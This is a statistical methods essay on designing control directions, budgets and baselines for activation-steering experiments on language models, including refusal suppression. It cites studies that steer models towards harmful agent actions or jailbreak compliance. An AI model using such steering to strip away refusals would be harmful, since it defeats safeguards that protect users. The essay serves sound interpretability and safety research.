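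She doesn't need the correction if she will claim success only when the candidate beats all three families. Suppose the candidate is no better than label-shuffled directions. She would then make a false claim only if it passed that comparison by chance, which happens at most 1% of the time at a 1% threshold. Requiring it to pass the other two comparisons as well can only lower that rate. Ninety-nine controls per family could then be enough. However, she has to commit to this rule beforehand and can't report beating one or two families as a partial success.

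The prediction interval has no smallest p-value, so a researcher can apply a strict threshold even with few controls. However, stricter thresholds depend on more extreme parts of the bell curve, where the assumption that the controls follow that curve is least reliable. At the 1% level, the candidate has to lie 11.5 standard deviations from the mean of three controls, 5.0 from the mean of five and 2.9 from the mean of 20. The invented candidate, at 3.2, passes only with 20 controls.

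### Stopping early

Running 299 controls on the invented experiment's 100 requests means generating 29,900 answers. If the candidate is no better than its controls, most of that work is unnecessary, because many of the first few dozen controls will match it. *Sequential Monte Carlo p-values* (Besag and Clifford, 1991) describes a rule for stopping early that keeps the p-value valid.

The researcher chooses in advance h, the number of matches at which she will stop, and K, the maximum number of controls. She then runs the controls one at a time. If the h-th match comes at control number L, she stops, and the p-value is h/L. If she runs all K controls and finds only b matches, fewer than h, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1), as before.

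Suppose a researcher stops once h = 5 controls have matched the candidate, or after K = 299 controls if that comes first. If controls 2, 6, 9, 15 and 20 match, she stops at the 20th with a p-value of 5/20, or .25, and saves 279 runs. If 30% of all controls match the candidate, she will stop after about 17 on average. She still has to run all 299 when fewer than five of them match, so the rule saves work only on weak candidates.

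The p-value h/L is valid if, when the candidate is just another control, h/L is at most h/l no more than a fraction h/l of the time, for any number l. h/L is that small only if L is at least l, which means that fewer than h of the first l − 1 controls matched the candidate. The candidate is then among the top h of the l effects from itself and those controls, which has probability h/l.

Under the coverage rule, a researcher who has decided to allow no matches can stop at the first control that matches the candidate, because the candidate has then failed the test. When 30% of controls match, this takes between three and four runs on average.

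Deciding whether to stop or continue based on the results, without a rule that accounts for this, produces too many false positives. Suppose a researcher plans 59 controls, finds one that matches or beats her candidate, and then extends the experiment to 93 because a test with 93 controls allows one such match. If her candidate lies exactly at the 95th percentile, it has a 4.8% chance of beating all of the first 59. The extension adds a 2.6% chance of passing, so the total error rate is 7.5% and the claim no longer has 95% confidence. If she had planned 93 controls from the beginning, the rate would have been 5%.

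### What one to twenty directions can support

Steering papers often use far fewer than 59 controls. That is too few for some of their claims, but other claims don't depend on how rare the candidate's effect is.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* doesn't specify how many random directions it used. Its notation has a separate random vector for each layer and each of the three causes of abstention it studies (ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests), which suggests one control per comparison. If so, no comparison could give a p-value below .5. The researchers note that this control comes from a single generation run, whereas they ran the candidate directions three times with different random seeds.

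The lack of any clear trend across the layers of the 36-layer model still makes it unlikely that random directions of that length usually change how often the model abstains. But vectors at different layers don't form one null distribution, since the same disturbance can have different effects at different depths. The conclusion that the candidates work because of their orientation would be more convincing if the paper had tested several dozen random directions at the layer where the candidates had the most effect. A single draw would probably miss a rare direction that worked just as well.

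Three random directions can support a stronger conclusion if their effects are small enough. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can use software tools and sometimes propose a harmful action while refusing in words. They found a direction associated with harmful actions in a small model, translated it into a larger model's activation space and steered the larger model both ways along it. They also steered it with three random directions at the same layer and strength.

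A rank test with three controls can't give a p-value below .25. But in the larger models, none of the random directions changed the rate of harmful actions by more than 1.63 percentage points in either direction. Three values in that range have a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points, so an effect of about 10 points would pass the prediction-interval test even in the worst case. The translated directions had the following effects.

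| Larger model | Steering towards harmful actions | Steering away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.0 points | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.5 points | −35.2 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.6 points | −7.7 points |

The effects in Qwen and Llama easily pass the test against random directions if the random effects roughly follow a bell curve. The two effects in Ministral might not, depending on how much the effects of its three random directions differed. This test doesn't cover other kinds of control. In Llama-3.1-70B, a control built from permuted labels raised the rate by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the candidate.

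With one match of this kind, the p-value can't be below 2/(K + 1), so the researchers would need at least 39 permuted-label controls, with no further matches, to reach .05. The match doesn't show that the labels are irrelevant, because a permuted-label direction can lie close to the candidate by chance. More permuted controls, reported with their cosines, would help distinguish a chance alignment from a general effect of how Bonás and colleagues built the direction.

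Five random directions can be enough when researchers need only their average. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) built steering directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then reassigned the letters and checked whether steering still favoured the original letter or followed the meaning to its new letter. Under all five reassignments, steering raised the original letter more than the new one, by 1.95 to 4.04 on a log-probability scale.

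They ran five random directions of equal length and subtracted the average effect, to correct for shifts that any disturbance might cause under a particular assignment of letters. The main claim compares two effects of the same direction, not the candidate with individual controls, so the smallest possible p-value of 1/6 doesn't matter here. The precision of the average does matter. With five directions, its standard error is the standard deviation across directions divided by √5, or about 45% of that standard deviation.

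The published confidence intervals leave this error out. One runs only from 4.59 to 4.67, but the researchers calculated it by resampling the test questions while keeping the five directions fixed. A second experiment, in which Gao and colleagues subtracted no random effects, suggests that the omission doesn't change the main finding. They also varied the order of the answers and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. The original letter or its counterpart still had the advantage over the meaning in three of the four models, but the meaning had the advantage in Qwen2.5-7B.

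The number of controls matters more for another claim in the same paper. Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to a small subspace that contained 15.4% of the direction's squared length but retained 96.3% of the effect. In each analysis, they compared a two-dimensional version of the subspace with ten random controls of matched covariance, whose entries vary together in the same pattern, and found that the subspace had the larger effect. Even if none of the ten had an effect as large as the subspace's, the p-value would be .09, and up to 26% of all such controls might have an effect that large.

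With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value for a single test is just below .05. Raj tested 109 settings, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and strength, and ran 20 controls from each of three families at every setting: random directions matched on length, random directions matched on KL divergence, and label-shuffled directions. The candidate direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls at 105 of the 109 settings for the length-matched controls, 92 for the KL-matched ones and 79 for the label-shuffled ones.

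Using the 97.5th percentile of 20 control values as a threshold gives a false-positive rate well above 2.5%. Software usually places that percentile about halfway between the largest and second-largest values, so a candidate can exceed it without beating all 20 controls. If the candidate were just another control, it would rank first with probability 1/21 and first or second with probability 2/21, so the false-positive rate is between 4.8% and 9.5%. Raj recognises the problem and treats these counts as descriptive evidence, not as calibrated significance tests, because each null distribution has only 20 directions.

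The counts are much stronger evidence about the candidates as a group. If they were all ordinary random directions, five to ten of the 109 settings would exceed the percentile on average, but 105 did. The settings aren't independent, because Raj reused only 28 learned directions at different strengths, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a large excess even among 28 directions. On new data, the candidates moved the probability of the intended answer by .124 on average, while the averages for all three control families were close to zero.

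This supports the claim that directions learned in this way usually do more than random ones, but not the claim that any particular direction does. The difference matters because, in the label-shuffled comparison, only 17 of the 32 settings in Llama 3.1 exceeded the percentile. Some KL-matched comparisons also had fewer than 20 controls. In Mistral, the search for a matching strength failed for 18% of the controls, leaving about 16 on average. With 16 controls, the smallest possible p-value is .059. To test all 109 settings separately against one family at the 5% level with Holm's correction, Raj would have needed 2,179 controls at each setting.

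## Dividing the budget between directions, prompts and repeated generations

A researcher who generates 10,000 answers under one random direction still has only one control direction. She will know almost exactly how often the model refuses under that direction, but not how far another random direction would move the refusal rate.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers sample or manipulate independently. In a null distribution over directions, that unit is the direction. Counting each answer as a unit instead is pseudoreplication, and it makes the error bars shrink as answers accumulate, even if the researcher tries no new directions.

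### The same mistake with words

Psychologists who study language used to make this mistake with words, and in 1973 Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". He illustrated it with a thought experiment from Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells to question claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters each draw a random set of nouns and verbs to compare. Because some words are easier than others, each experimenter's nouns will differ a little from her verbs even if nouns and verbs in general don't differ. With enough participants, both experimenters will find a significant difference, possibly in opposite directions. Neither can extend her result to all nouns and verbs, because it holds only for the words she drew.

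Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, restate Clark's main point that if the analysis ignores differences between words, the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of participants grows. When Forster and Dickinson ran simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, false positives were at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same case about social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Experimenters in that field often show participants photographs of a few people who stand for a whole ethnic group. The paper recommends statistical models that treat both the participants and the photographs as samples from larger populations.

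The control directions in a steering experiment correspond to the words or photographs in a psychology experiment, and the generated answers correspond to the participants. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend stimulus sampling, which means using several instances of a category whenever the instances may differ. Random directions do differ, so one can't represent the rest.

### Splitting the variance

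In the invented experiment, the refusal rate under random directions has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a variance of 25 squared points. Part of that variance exists because some directions suppress refusals more than others. The rest exists because the model's answers vary by chance, even under the same direction. Independent sources of variance add up, and averaging over G generations per request divides the chance part by G:

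variance of a control's measured effect = σ_D² + σ_G²/G

Here σ_D² is the variance between directions, and σ_G² is the variance from generating one answer per request. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly splits the variance in benchmark scores into variance between questions and variance between answers to the same question.

To estimate σ_G², the researcher can generate two answers to each request under the same direction and count how often they disagree. If the model refuses a request with probability p, the two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single answer. Suppose 28% of the pairs disagree. The variance of a single answer is then .14 on average, and the variance of a refusal rate over 100 requests is .0014, or 14 squared percentage points. If the refusal rates vary between directions by 25 squared percentage points in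 total, the other 11 come from real differences between directions.

Four generations per request reduce the total variance from 25 to 14.5, and 100 reduce it to 11.1. Adding more generations cannot reduce it below 11, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

Error bars based only on generation noise leave out those 11 squared points. If a researcher uses them to compare two random directions, the difference will be significant at the 5% level in 14% of comparisons with one generation per request, 34% with four and 83% with 100. These differences are real, but they reflect only the ordinary variation between random directions.

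The split is uncertain when there are few directions. With 20 directions, the interval of 3.8 to 7.3 points for the standard deviation means the variance between directions could be anywhere from almost zero to 39. The share due to generation also depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling from the same model and prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance. At temperature zero, most repeated answers are identical, so repeating generations would waste most of the compute.

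### What the same compute buys

Suppose the researcher can generate 8,000 control answers, enough to run her 100 requests 80 times. She can use them to test many directions or to repeat the generations many times for each direction. The table assumes that the control effects follow a bell curve.

| Directions | Generations per request | Standard deviation of the controls | Standard error of their average | Gap a candidate needs at the 5% level |
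|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | unknown (truly 3.3) | unknown (truly 3.3) | can't be calculated |
| 5 | 16 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 8.2 points |
| 80 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 10.0 points |

More directions give a more precise estimate of the average control effect. With K directions and G generations per direction, the variance of that estimate is (σ_D² + σ_G²/G)/K, where σ_D² is the variance between directions and σ_G² is the variance between generations for the same direction. If the total number of generations, KG, is fixed, the variance is smallest when G is 1.

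The gap a candidate needs is smallest in the middle of the table. Repeated generations make the controls' measured effects less noisy, so a candidate stands out more easily. With fewer than about 20 directions, however, the researcher can't estimate the spread of those effects well enough to benefit. If she trusts that the effects follow a bell curve, 20 directions with four generations each are the best choice in the table. Otherwise 80 directions are safer, because she can see whether a few have very large effects, and her smallest possible rank p-value drops from .048 to .012.

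The candidate must have as many generations per request as the controls. If the controls had four and the candidate only one, the candidate's score would be noisier than the control scores that make up the null distribution. A candidate that was no better than a random direction would then pass a two-sided 5% test about 14% of the time.

### Claims about prompts in general

A direction may suppress refusals of requests about chemistry but not of requests about fraud. Statisticians call this an interaction between prompt and direction. If the researcher's claim covers only her 100 requests, the interaction is part of each direction's real effect on them. But if her claim is about harmful requests in general, the interaction is another source of error, because the directions would have ranked differently on another 100 requests.

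With n prompts, the variance becomes

a + b/n + c/(nG)

where a is the variance between directions in their average effect over all such prompts, b is the variance of the interaction and c is the variance of a single answer. In the invented experiment c is 1,400 squared points. Suppose b is 100, so that the effect of a direction typically varies by 10 points from one request to another. The total of 25 then consists of 10 for a, 1 for b/n and 14 for c/n.

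With ten requests, the three terms would be 10, 10 and 140, and the standard deviation would be 12.6 points. With 400 requests and one generation each, the total variance is 13.75. Four generations for each of the original 100 requests require the same number of answers but give 14.5, because repeats reduce only the last term. New requests are therefore a better use of compute than repeated generations, if the researcher can find enough of the same kind.

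The interaction can be much larger than this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier studies in which vectors that worked on average had no effect or the opposite effect on some samples. In Braun's own experiments on 36 data sets, steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. A researcher can measure this agreement before steering, and low agreement is a reason to plan for more prompts.

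Testing every condition on the same prompts doesn't remove the interaction. Chang and Lane show this with invented ratings of ice cream and cake, each in the same three flavours. Averaged over flavours, ice cream is rated higher than cake (p = .001), but it is rated much higher in two flavours and lower in the third. An analysis that treats the flavours as a sample gives p = .180, so the data don't support a claim about flavours in general.

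### Pairing on the same prompts

Using the same prompts in every condition does remove another source of error. The model refuses some prompts more readily than others, whichever direction the researcher uses. If one direction were tested on prompts that the model refuses more readily, its effect could look weaker or stronger than it is. When two directions are tested on the same prompts, these differences cancel out when the researcher subtracts one direction's result from the other's. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, make the same point about participants who take part in both conditions. Differences in their average scores drop out of the standard error, but differences in how they respond to the treatment remain.

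The gain depends on how much generation noise is left. With a refusal rate of 78%, an answer to a randomly chosen request has a variance of .78 × .22, or 1,716 squared percentage points. Generation noise accounts for 1,400 of these and the interaction for 100. The remaining 216 come from differences between requests that are common to all directions. Suppose the researcher compares two particular random directions.

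| Generations per request | Variance of the difference, separate sets of 100 requests | Same 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

Pairing removes about an eighth of the variance with one generation per request and more than half with 16, so it is most useful when researchers run many generations per request.

### Resampling whole prompts and whole directions

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data that the researcher already has. If she draws single answers, she treats them as independent, but answers to the same prompt resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026) gives the survey statistician Kish's formula for the cost of that resemblance. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the average is

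1 + ρ(m − 1)

times what it would be if the answers were independent, where ρ is the share of the variance that answers to the same prompt have in common. In the invented experiment ρ is 316/1,716, or .18. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, the factor is 19.2, so 10,000 answers are worth about 520 independent ones.

The remedy is to resample whole prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the unit is a prompt with its paraphrases and all their answers. This reduces 195 rows of data to 75 units for one measurement and 670 rows to 52 for another. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares eight answers per prompt from each of four models, adds that resampling must keep a prompt's answers from all models together. Otherwise the analysis loses the benefit of pairing.

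When an experiment uses control directions, the researcher needs to resample both the requests and the controls. She draws 100 requests with replacement from her 100, keeping each request's answers under the candidate and every control. She also draws control directions with replacement, keeping all the answers for each. She includes the candidate every time because the claim is about that direction. She then recalculates the gap between the candidate and the controls' average. After repeating the procedure several thousand times, she takes the middle 95% of the gaps as her interval.

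If a researcher resamples only the requests, her interval describes how the gap would vary with new requests and the same control directions. This choice can matter a lot with five controls, as in the very narrow interval Gao and colleagues published.

Two-way resampling counts the noise in individual answers about three times (through the drawn directions, the drawn requests and their combination), which makes the interval too wide when that noise is large. With few directions, the interval tends to be too narrow instead. If there are only three, one resample in nine contains the same direction three times and so has no variation between directions. *GYROval* warns of a similar problem in comparisons of 11 to 20 language models, where tests at the 5% level give false positives 8–12% of the time. A researcher with so few directions should use the t distribution instead.

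### The smallest effect a design could detect

Papers often use control directions to support a claim of no effect, for instance that random steering leaves refusals unchanged. A non-significant result supports that claim only if the experiment would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of repeated experiments, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

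The smallest detectable effect is larger with few directions, because the researcher also has to estimate the spread across directions. Suppose she has rerun the unsteered model enough times to know that its refusal rate is 82%. If the standard deviation across directions is 5 points, the smallest average effect of random directions she could detect is 16 points with three directions, 8.4 with five, 3.3 with 20 and 1.6 with 80. If the true average effect is 4 points, an experiment with three directions would miss it about six times out of seven.

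Even an unlimited number of answers generated under those three directions would raise the chance of detecting the 4-point effect only from 14% to 23%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit in psychology, where adding participants can't make up for a small set of stimuli.

A single sham run, meaning a fresh run of the unsteered model, has a chance error of 3 or 4 points. Every control is compared with the same sham run, so adding directions doesn't average out this error. The researcher also needs to repeat the sham run.

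### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the data exclude effects of that size, whether positive or negative. At the 5% level, this requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the chosen margin. For example, if the margin is 5 points and random directions lower refusals by 4 points on average, the interval must still exclude a drop of 5 points or more.

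| Random directions | 90% interval for the average change | Significantly different from zero | Equivalent to zero within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −12.4 to +4.4 | no | no |
| 20 | −5.9 to −2.1 | yes | no |
| 80 | −4.9 to −3.1 | yes | yes |

With three directions, the researcher can neither establish that random steering has an effect nor rule one out. With 80, she can say that it lowers refusals on average, but too little to matter by her own standard. Individual directions may still have larger effects.

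Controls can have too few runs to detect even a large effect. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested whether an automatic warning helped software agents recover when their tools sometimes returned plausible but wrong data. Across four models, the warning raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Control experiments that changed details such as the warning's wording and timing found differences of less than 3 points. But in simulations, the smallest detectable difference was 17 to 19 points for controls with 114 pairs of runs, and 23 points for one with 50 pairs. Changing a detail could therefore have had about as large an effect as the warning itself and gone undetected. The paper states that these null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence".

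In the control with 50 pairs, agents completed 35 tasks with the warning and 35 without it. Although the totals were equal, nine tasks succeeded only with the warning and nine only without it, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −16 to +16 points.

In another control, where the tools worked properly, the warning system made no difference on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −5.3 to +5.3 points, although the simulation had put the smallest detectable difference at 17 points. Only 10 of the 114 pairs had different outcomes, and the simulation probably assumed more. The smallest detectable difference is useful for planning an experiment, but once the data have been collected, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects a null result rules out.

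A null result can also be precise but apply only to the settings tested. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found directions associated with false answers in seven models and steered along them at six strengths. On 500 trivia questions, steering corrected no wrong answers in any model at any strength. The most accurate model had answered about 180 questions wrongly, so even there the data exclude a correction rate above roughly 1.7% for questions of this kind. A bigger weakness than sampling error is that the researchers steered at only one layer and one token position, so they can't tell whether the direction plays no causal role or the settings were wrong. A positive control with the same settings would help distinguish these explanations.

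### When the judge makes different mistakes on steered text

More directions, prompts and generations reduce random error, but they don't correct a judge's systematic mistakes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes noise across items, prompt wordings and repeated runs, which shrinks with averaging, from error due to the scoring method, which remains until researchers compare several methods. That error can be large. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

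Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. The measured rate is

sr + f(1 − r)

If s and f are the same with and without steering, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (s − f). A poor judge then makes effects look smaller but doesn't create them.

If the judge's accuracy depends on the condition, the measured refusal rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose the model refuses 82% of requests with and without steering, and the judge wrongly labels 2% of the other answers as refusals in both conditions. The judge correctly labels 98% of ordinary refusals but only 90% of steered ones, perhaps because steering makes them clumsy or unusually polite. The measured rate then falls from 80.72% to 74.16%, and with enough answers this drop of 6.56 points would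 be highly statistically significant.

Control directions reveal the judge's error only if they change the text in the same way as the candidate does. If random directions make refusals clumsy and the candidate makes them polite, the judge may treat the two differently. Researchers therefore need people to check a sample of answers from every condition without knowing which condition each answer came from. Gao and colleagues did this for their free-text experiment, in which three judge models scored 918 answers and the researchers took the median score for each. Two people who didn't know the conditions then checked 180 answers, chosen in advance to cover every combination of model, behaviour and steering strength, and a third person settled disagreements.

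When checking the judge's accuracy, the researcher needs about 135 genuine refusals from each condition to have 80% power to detect a drop from 98% to 90% in the share the judge recognizes. With 50 from each, she could easily miss the drop and attribute the judge's errors to the candidate direction.

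## When prompts are picked for how they behaved at baseline

In the invented experiment, the researcher kept 100 requests that the model had refused in a screening run. In a fresh run with nothing changed, the model refused only 82 of them, because some of the original refusals were luck. This 18-point drop is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result on a noisy measurement to be less extreme the next time.

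### Why extreme measurements move back towards the average

Medical researchers face the same problem when they treat the patients with the worst readings. *Implementation Science Workshop* discusses programmes for "super-utilizers", patients who use far more health care than most. Some of the care a patient uses in a year is stable, such as treatment for a chronic illness, and some depends on chance, such as treatment after an accident. Patients with the highest use in one year probably had unusually bad luck, so on average they will use less care the next year even without a programme. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, call this a group phenomenon. The chosen group's average moves towards the population's, and researchers can easily mistake that change for an effect of the treatment.

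To work out how far the average moves, suppose each measurement is the sum of a stable part T, which is the same both times, and independent noise. Both measurements then have the same mean μ and the same variance, Var(T) + Var(noise). Since only T makes them vary together, their covariance is Var(T), and their correlation is

ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(noise))

Now suppose that the expected second measurement is a linear function of the first, a + b × first. Averaging over all cases gives μ = a + bμ, so a = μ − bμ. The slope b of such a line is the covariance divided by the variance of the first measurement, which here equals ρ. Substituting both gives

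E[second | first] = μ + ρ(first − μ)

The expected second measurement is ρ times as far from the mean as the first. The average shift toward the mean is therefore zero when ρ = 1 and complete when ρ = 0, as with two independent random numbers. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), whose paper is also called *Regression to the mean*, find that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its baseline value. In the formula, more error lowers ρ, and choosing extreme cases increases the first measurement's distance from μ.

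If the two variances differ, the slope is ρ times the second standard deviation divided by the first. In an example from *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, parents and children both average 68.2 inches in height, with standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches and a correlation of 0.5, so the slope is 0.7. A parent of 70.2 inches is one standard deviation above average, but the child's expected height of 69.6 inches is only half a standard deviation above.

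### Requests that the model refused once

When a model samples its answers, each request has its own probability p of being refused. Suppose these probabilities follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution across the pool of requests, so the number of requests with a probability near p is proportional to p⁷(1 − p). The average probability is 80%, and nine in ten requests have a probability between 57% and 96%.

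A request survives the screening run with probability p, its chance of being refused, so one with a 90% chance of refusal is more likely to survive than one with a 60% chance. Multiplying the original distribution by p gives a distribution proportional to p⁸(1 − p) for the survivors, which is Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 9/11, or 82%. On average, the survivors are only slightly more likely to be refused than the requests in the original pool. But all of them were refused in the screening run, so an untouched model's refusal rate appears to fall 18 points on the next run, from 100% to 82%.

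The regression formula gives the same result. If a refusal counts as 1 and a compliance as 0, the correlation between two answers to the same request is the variance of p divided by μ(1 − μ), which is 1/11. For requests refused in the first run, the expected refusal rate in the second is .8 + (1/11)(1 − .8), or .818. The linear formula is exact here because the first answer has only two possible values, and a line can always pass through two points.

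Screening requests several times and keeping only those the model refused every time reduces the drop, but slowly, because each further refusal adds only one to the first parameter of the Beta distribution.

| Refusals required in the screening | Share of the pool that qualifies | Refusal rate in a fresh run | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 9/11 = 82% | 18 points |
| 2 of 2 | 65% | 10/12 = 83% | 17 points |
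| 5 of 5 | 40% | 13/15 = 87% | 13 points |
| 10 of 10 | 21% | 18/20 = 90% | 10 points |
| 20 of 20 | 9% | 28/30 = 93% | 7 points |

After 20 screening runs, the researcher has thrown away nine tenths of her requests and still has a bias of 7 points. Her results also now apply only to requests that the model refuses very firmly.

This pool is probably noisier than most collections of harmful prompts. Over five runs, the model would give both refusals and compliant answers to 60% of the requests, whereas Larsen saw labels change on only 13% to 24% of harmful prompts at temperature 1. A pool with the same 80% average can have a rate close to Larsen's if most of its requests have a refusal probability near 0% or 100%. In a Beta(0.4, 0.1) pool, 22% of the requests would receive both answers over five runs, and the drop after one screening run would be 7 points instead of 18. Regression is smaller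 when the model is more consistent, so researchers have to measure consistency on their own prompts to know how much regression to expect.

The problem remains even when the test set is balanced. Joad and colleagues balanced their test prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of them. If a researcher drew such a set from the Beta(8, 2) pool and ran the model again, it would refuse 82% of the prompts it had refused before and 73% of the others. The overall refusal rate would rise from 50% to 77% without any intervention, because both halves come from a pool that averages 80%. Steering towards refusal would look 27 points more effective than it is, and steering against refusal would look less effective. How much this affects Joad and colleagues' results depends on how consistently their models answer the same prompt.

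### When repeating the run changes nothing

Many researchers use greedy decoding (temperature zero), so a second run gives the same answers apart from small numerical differences. If the prompts were picked because the model refused them, the refusal rate stays at 100%. Rerunning the baseline therefore seems to show that selection did no harm.

Selection can still bias the comparison with a steered run. *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* explains that regression to the mean occurs whenever two measurements aren't perfectly correlated, even without measurement error. In a steering experiment, the two measurements are the model's answer without steering and its answer when steered along a random direction.

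Suppose that the untouched model refuses 800 of 1,000 requests, and that a random direction changes 80 of the answers.

| | Refuses under the random direction | Complies under the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the untouched model | 760 | 40 |
| Answered by the untouched model | 40 | 160 |

The model still refuses 800 requests, so the random direction has no net effect across the pool. But the refusal rate falls from 100% to 95% among the 800 requests that the untouched model refused, and rises from 0% to 20% among the other 200. The correlation between the two sets of answers is .75, so the formula gives .8 + .75(1 − .8) = .95, which matches the 95% refusal rate in the first group.

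A researcher who measures her sham floor on the whole pool gets a floor of zero. If she then tests a candidate direction on only the 800 refused requests and the model complies with 40 of them, she will report a 5-point effect. A meaningless direction would have produced the same 5 points on those requests, so the floor from the whole pool doesn't apply to them.

The flips can occur even if the model's answers are deterministic. Suppose the model refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying, and call the difference the refusal margin. A random direction raises this margin on some requests and lowers it on others. If the margin is 1, lowering it by 2 makes the model comply, while raising it by 2 leaves the refusal unchanged. In a set of requests that the model refused at baseline, only decreases in the margin can change the refusal rate.

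Recording the margin itself, for instance as a logit difference, avoids much of this. If half of the requests with a margin of 1 go up by 2 and half go down by 2, the average margin is still 1, but the model now complies with half of them. The margins before and after are imperfectly correlated, but the later ones are also more spread out, so the slope of the regression line is still 1. This works only if the average shift is zero at every starting margin. If the disturbance pulls large margins towards zero, the average margin of a selected set will still fall.

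The counts in *From Behavior to Mechanism* provide a small real example. In one half of that experiment, ablating a random direction reduced the number of derailing answers from 21 to 19 out of 50. Four items changed category, so three must have stopped derailing and one must have started. Ablating the fitted direction stopped 12 items from derailing and caused none to start.

| | All 50 items | The 21 items that derailed at baseline |
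|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42% | 100% |
| Random direction ablated | 38% | 86% |
| Fitted direction ablated | 18% | 43% |

The random direction lowered the rate by 4 points across all 50 items, but would have lowered it by 14 points among the 21 items that a researcher might have selected. The paper reports all 50, so this selection effect doesn't distort its comparison. The 14-point drop comes from only three items, which is too few to estimate a floor, and in the other half of the experiment the random direction changed no outcomes.

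An unfiltered set of prompts can be just as one-sided if the model refuses all of them. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models on all 100 harmful prompts in the public test set JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of them under greedy decoding, so steering could only raise compliance. Across 1,000 random directions, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%. Garbled answers don't explain the rise, because the judge counted incoherent text as safe.

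These figures are a sound floor for testing a candidate on the same models and prompts at the same strength. They don't measure how random steering affects requests that the unsteered model answers harmfully, some of which the steered model might refuse. The floor also depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. For Llama, compliance under random directions averaged 13% on requests about fraud and deception and 0.1% on requests for sexual content, so a filter that kept mostly fraud requests would raise the floor from under 5% towards 13%.

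### Selected prompts against unselected ones

According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, regression is easily mistaken for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group. To be equivalent, the comparison group must be selected by the same rule. Suppose the researcher in the invented experiment had measured her floor by running the untouched model twice on all 1,000 requests. It would have refused about 800 each time, so the floor would have been close to zero, and she would have attributed the full 38-point drop from the screening run to the candidate. But the refusal rate on her 100 selected requests fell 18 points even with the untouched model.

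Matching the two groups on their screening score isn't enough either. Suppose she compares her harmful requests with borderline ones from a pool whose refusal probabilities follow a Beta(3, 7) distribution, with a mean of 30%. She keeps only requests that the model refused in a single screening run, so both groups start at 100%. In a fresh run without steering, the harmful group falls to 82%, but the borderline group falls to 4/11, or 36%. If she steered only the borderline group, she could mistake this 46-point difference for an effect of steering.

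Each group regresses towards the average of the pool it came from, and that average depends on how the researcher defines the pool. *Scientific Misunderstanding* gives the example of a male student whose expected weight change depends on whether he is compared with the average for men or for both sexes. The paper also argues against treating regression as a cause. In the refusal example, the randomness of the model's answers and the researcher's choice of requests are the causes, and both can be measured.

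### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

The simplest correction is to run the untouched model again on the selected requests and compare the steered run with that. The baseline falls from 100% to 82%, and the candidate's apparent effect falls from 38 points to 20. A third untouched run would again give about 82%, because the regression to the mean happens once, between the run used for selection and all later ones. Averaging several fresh runs therefore gives a more precise baseline, as long as the researcher leaves out the screening run. Including it with four fresh runs would raise the baseline to about 86% and restore about 4 points of the bias.

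A fresh baseline doesn't correct for general disturbance. With greedy decoding it corrects almost nothing, because the fresh run repeats the screening run.

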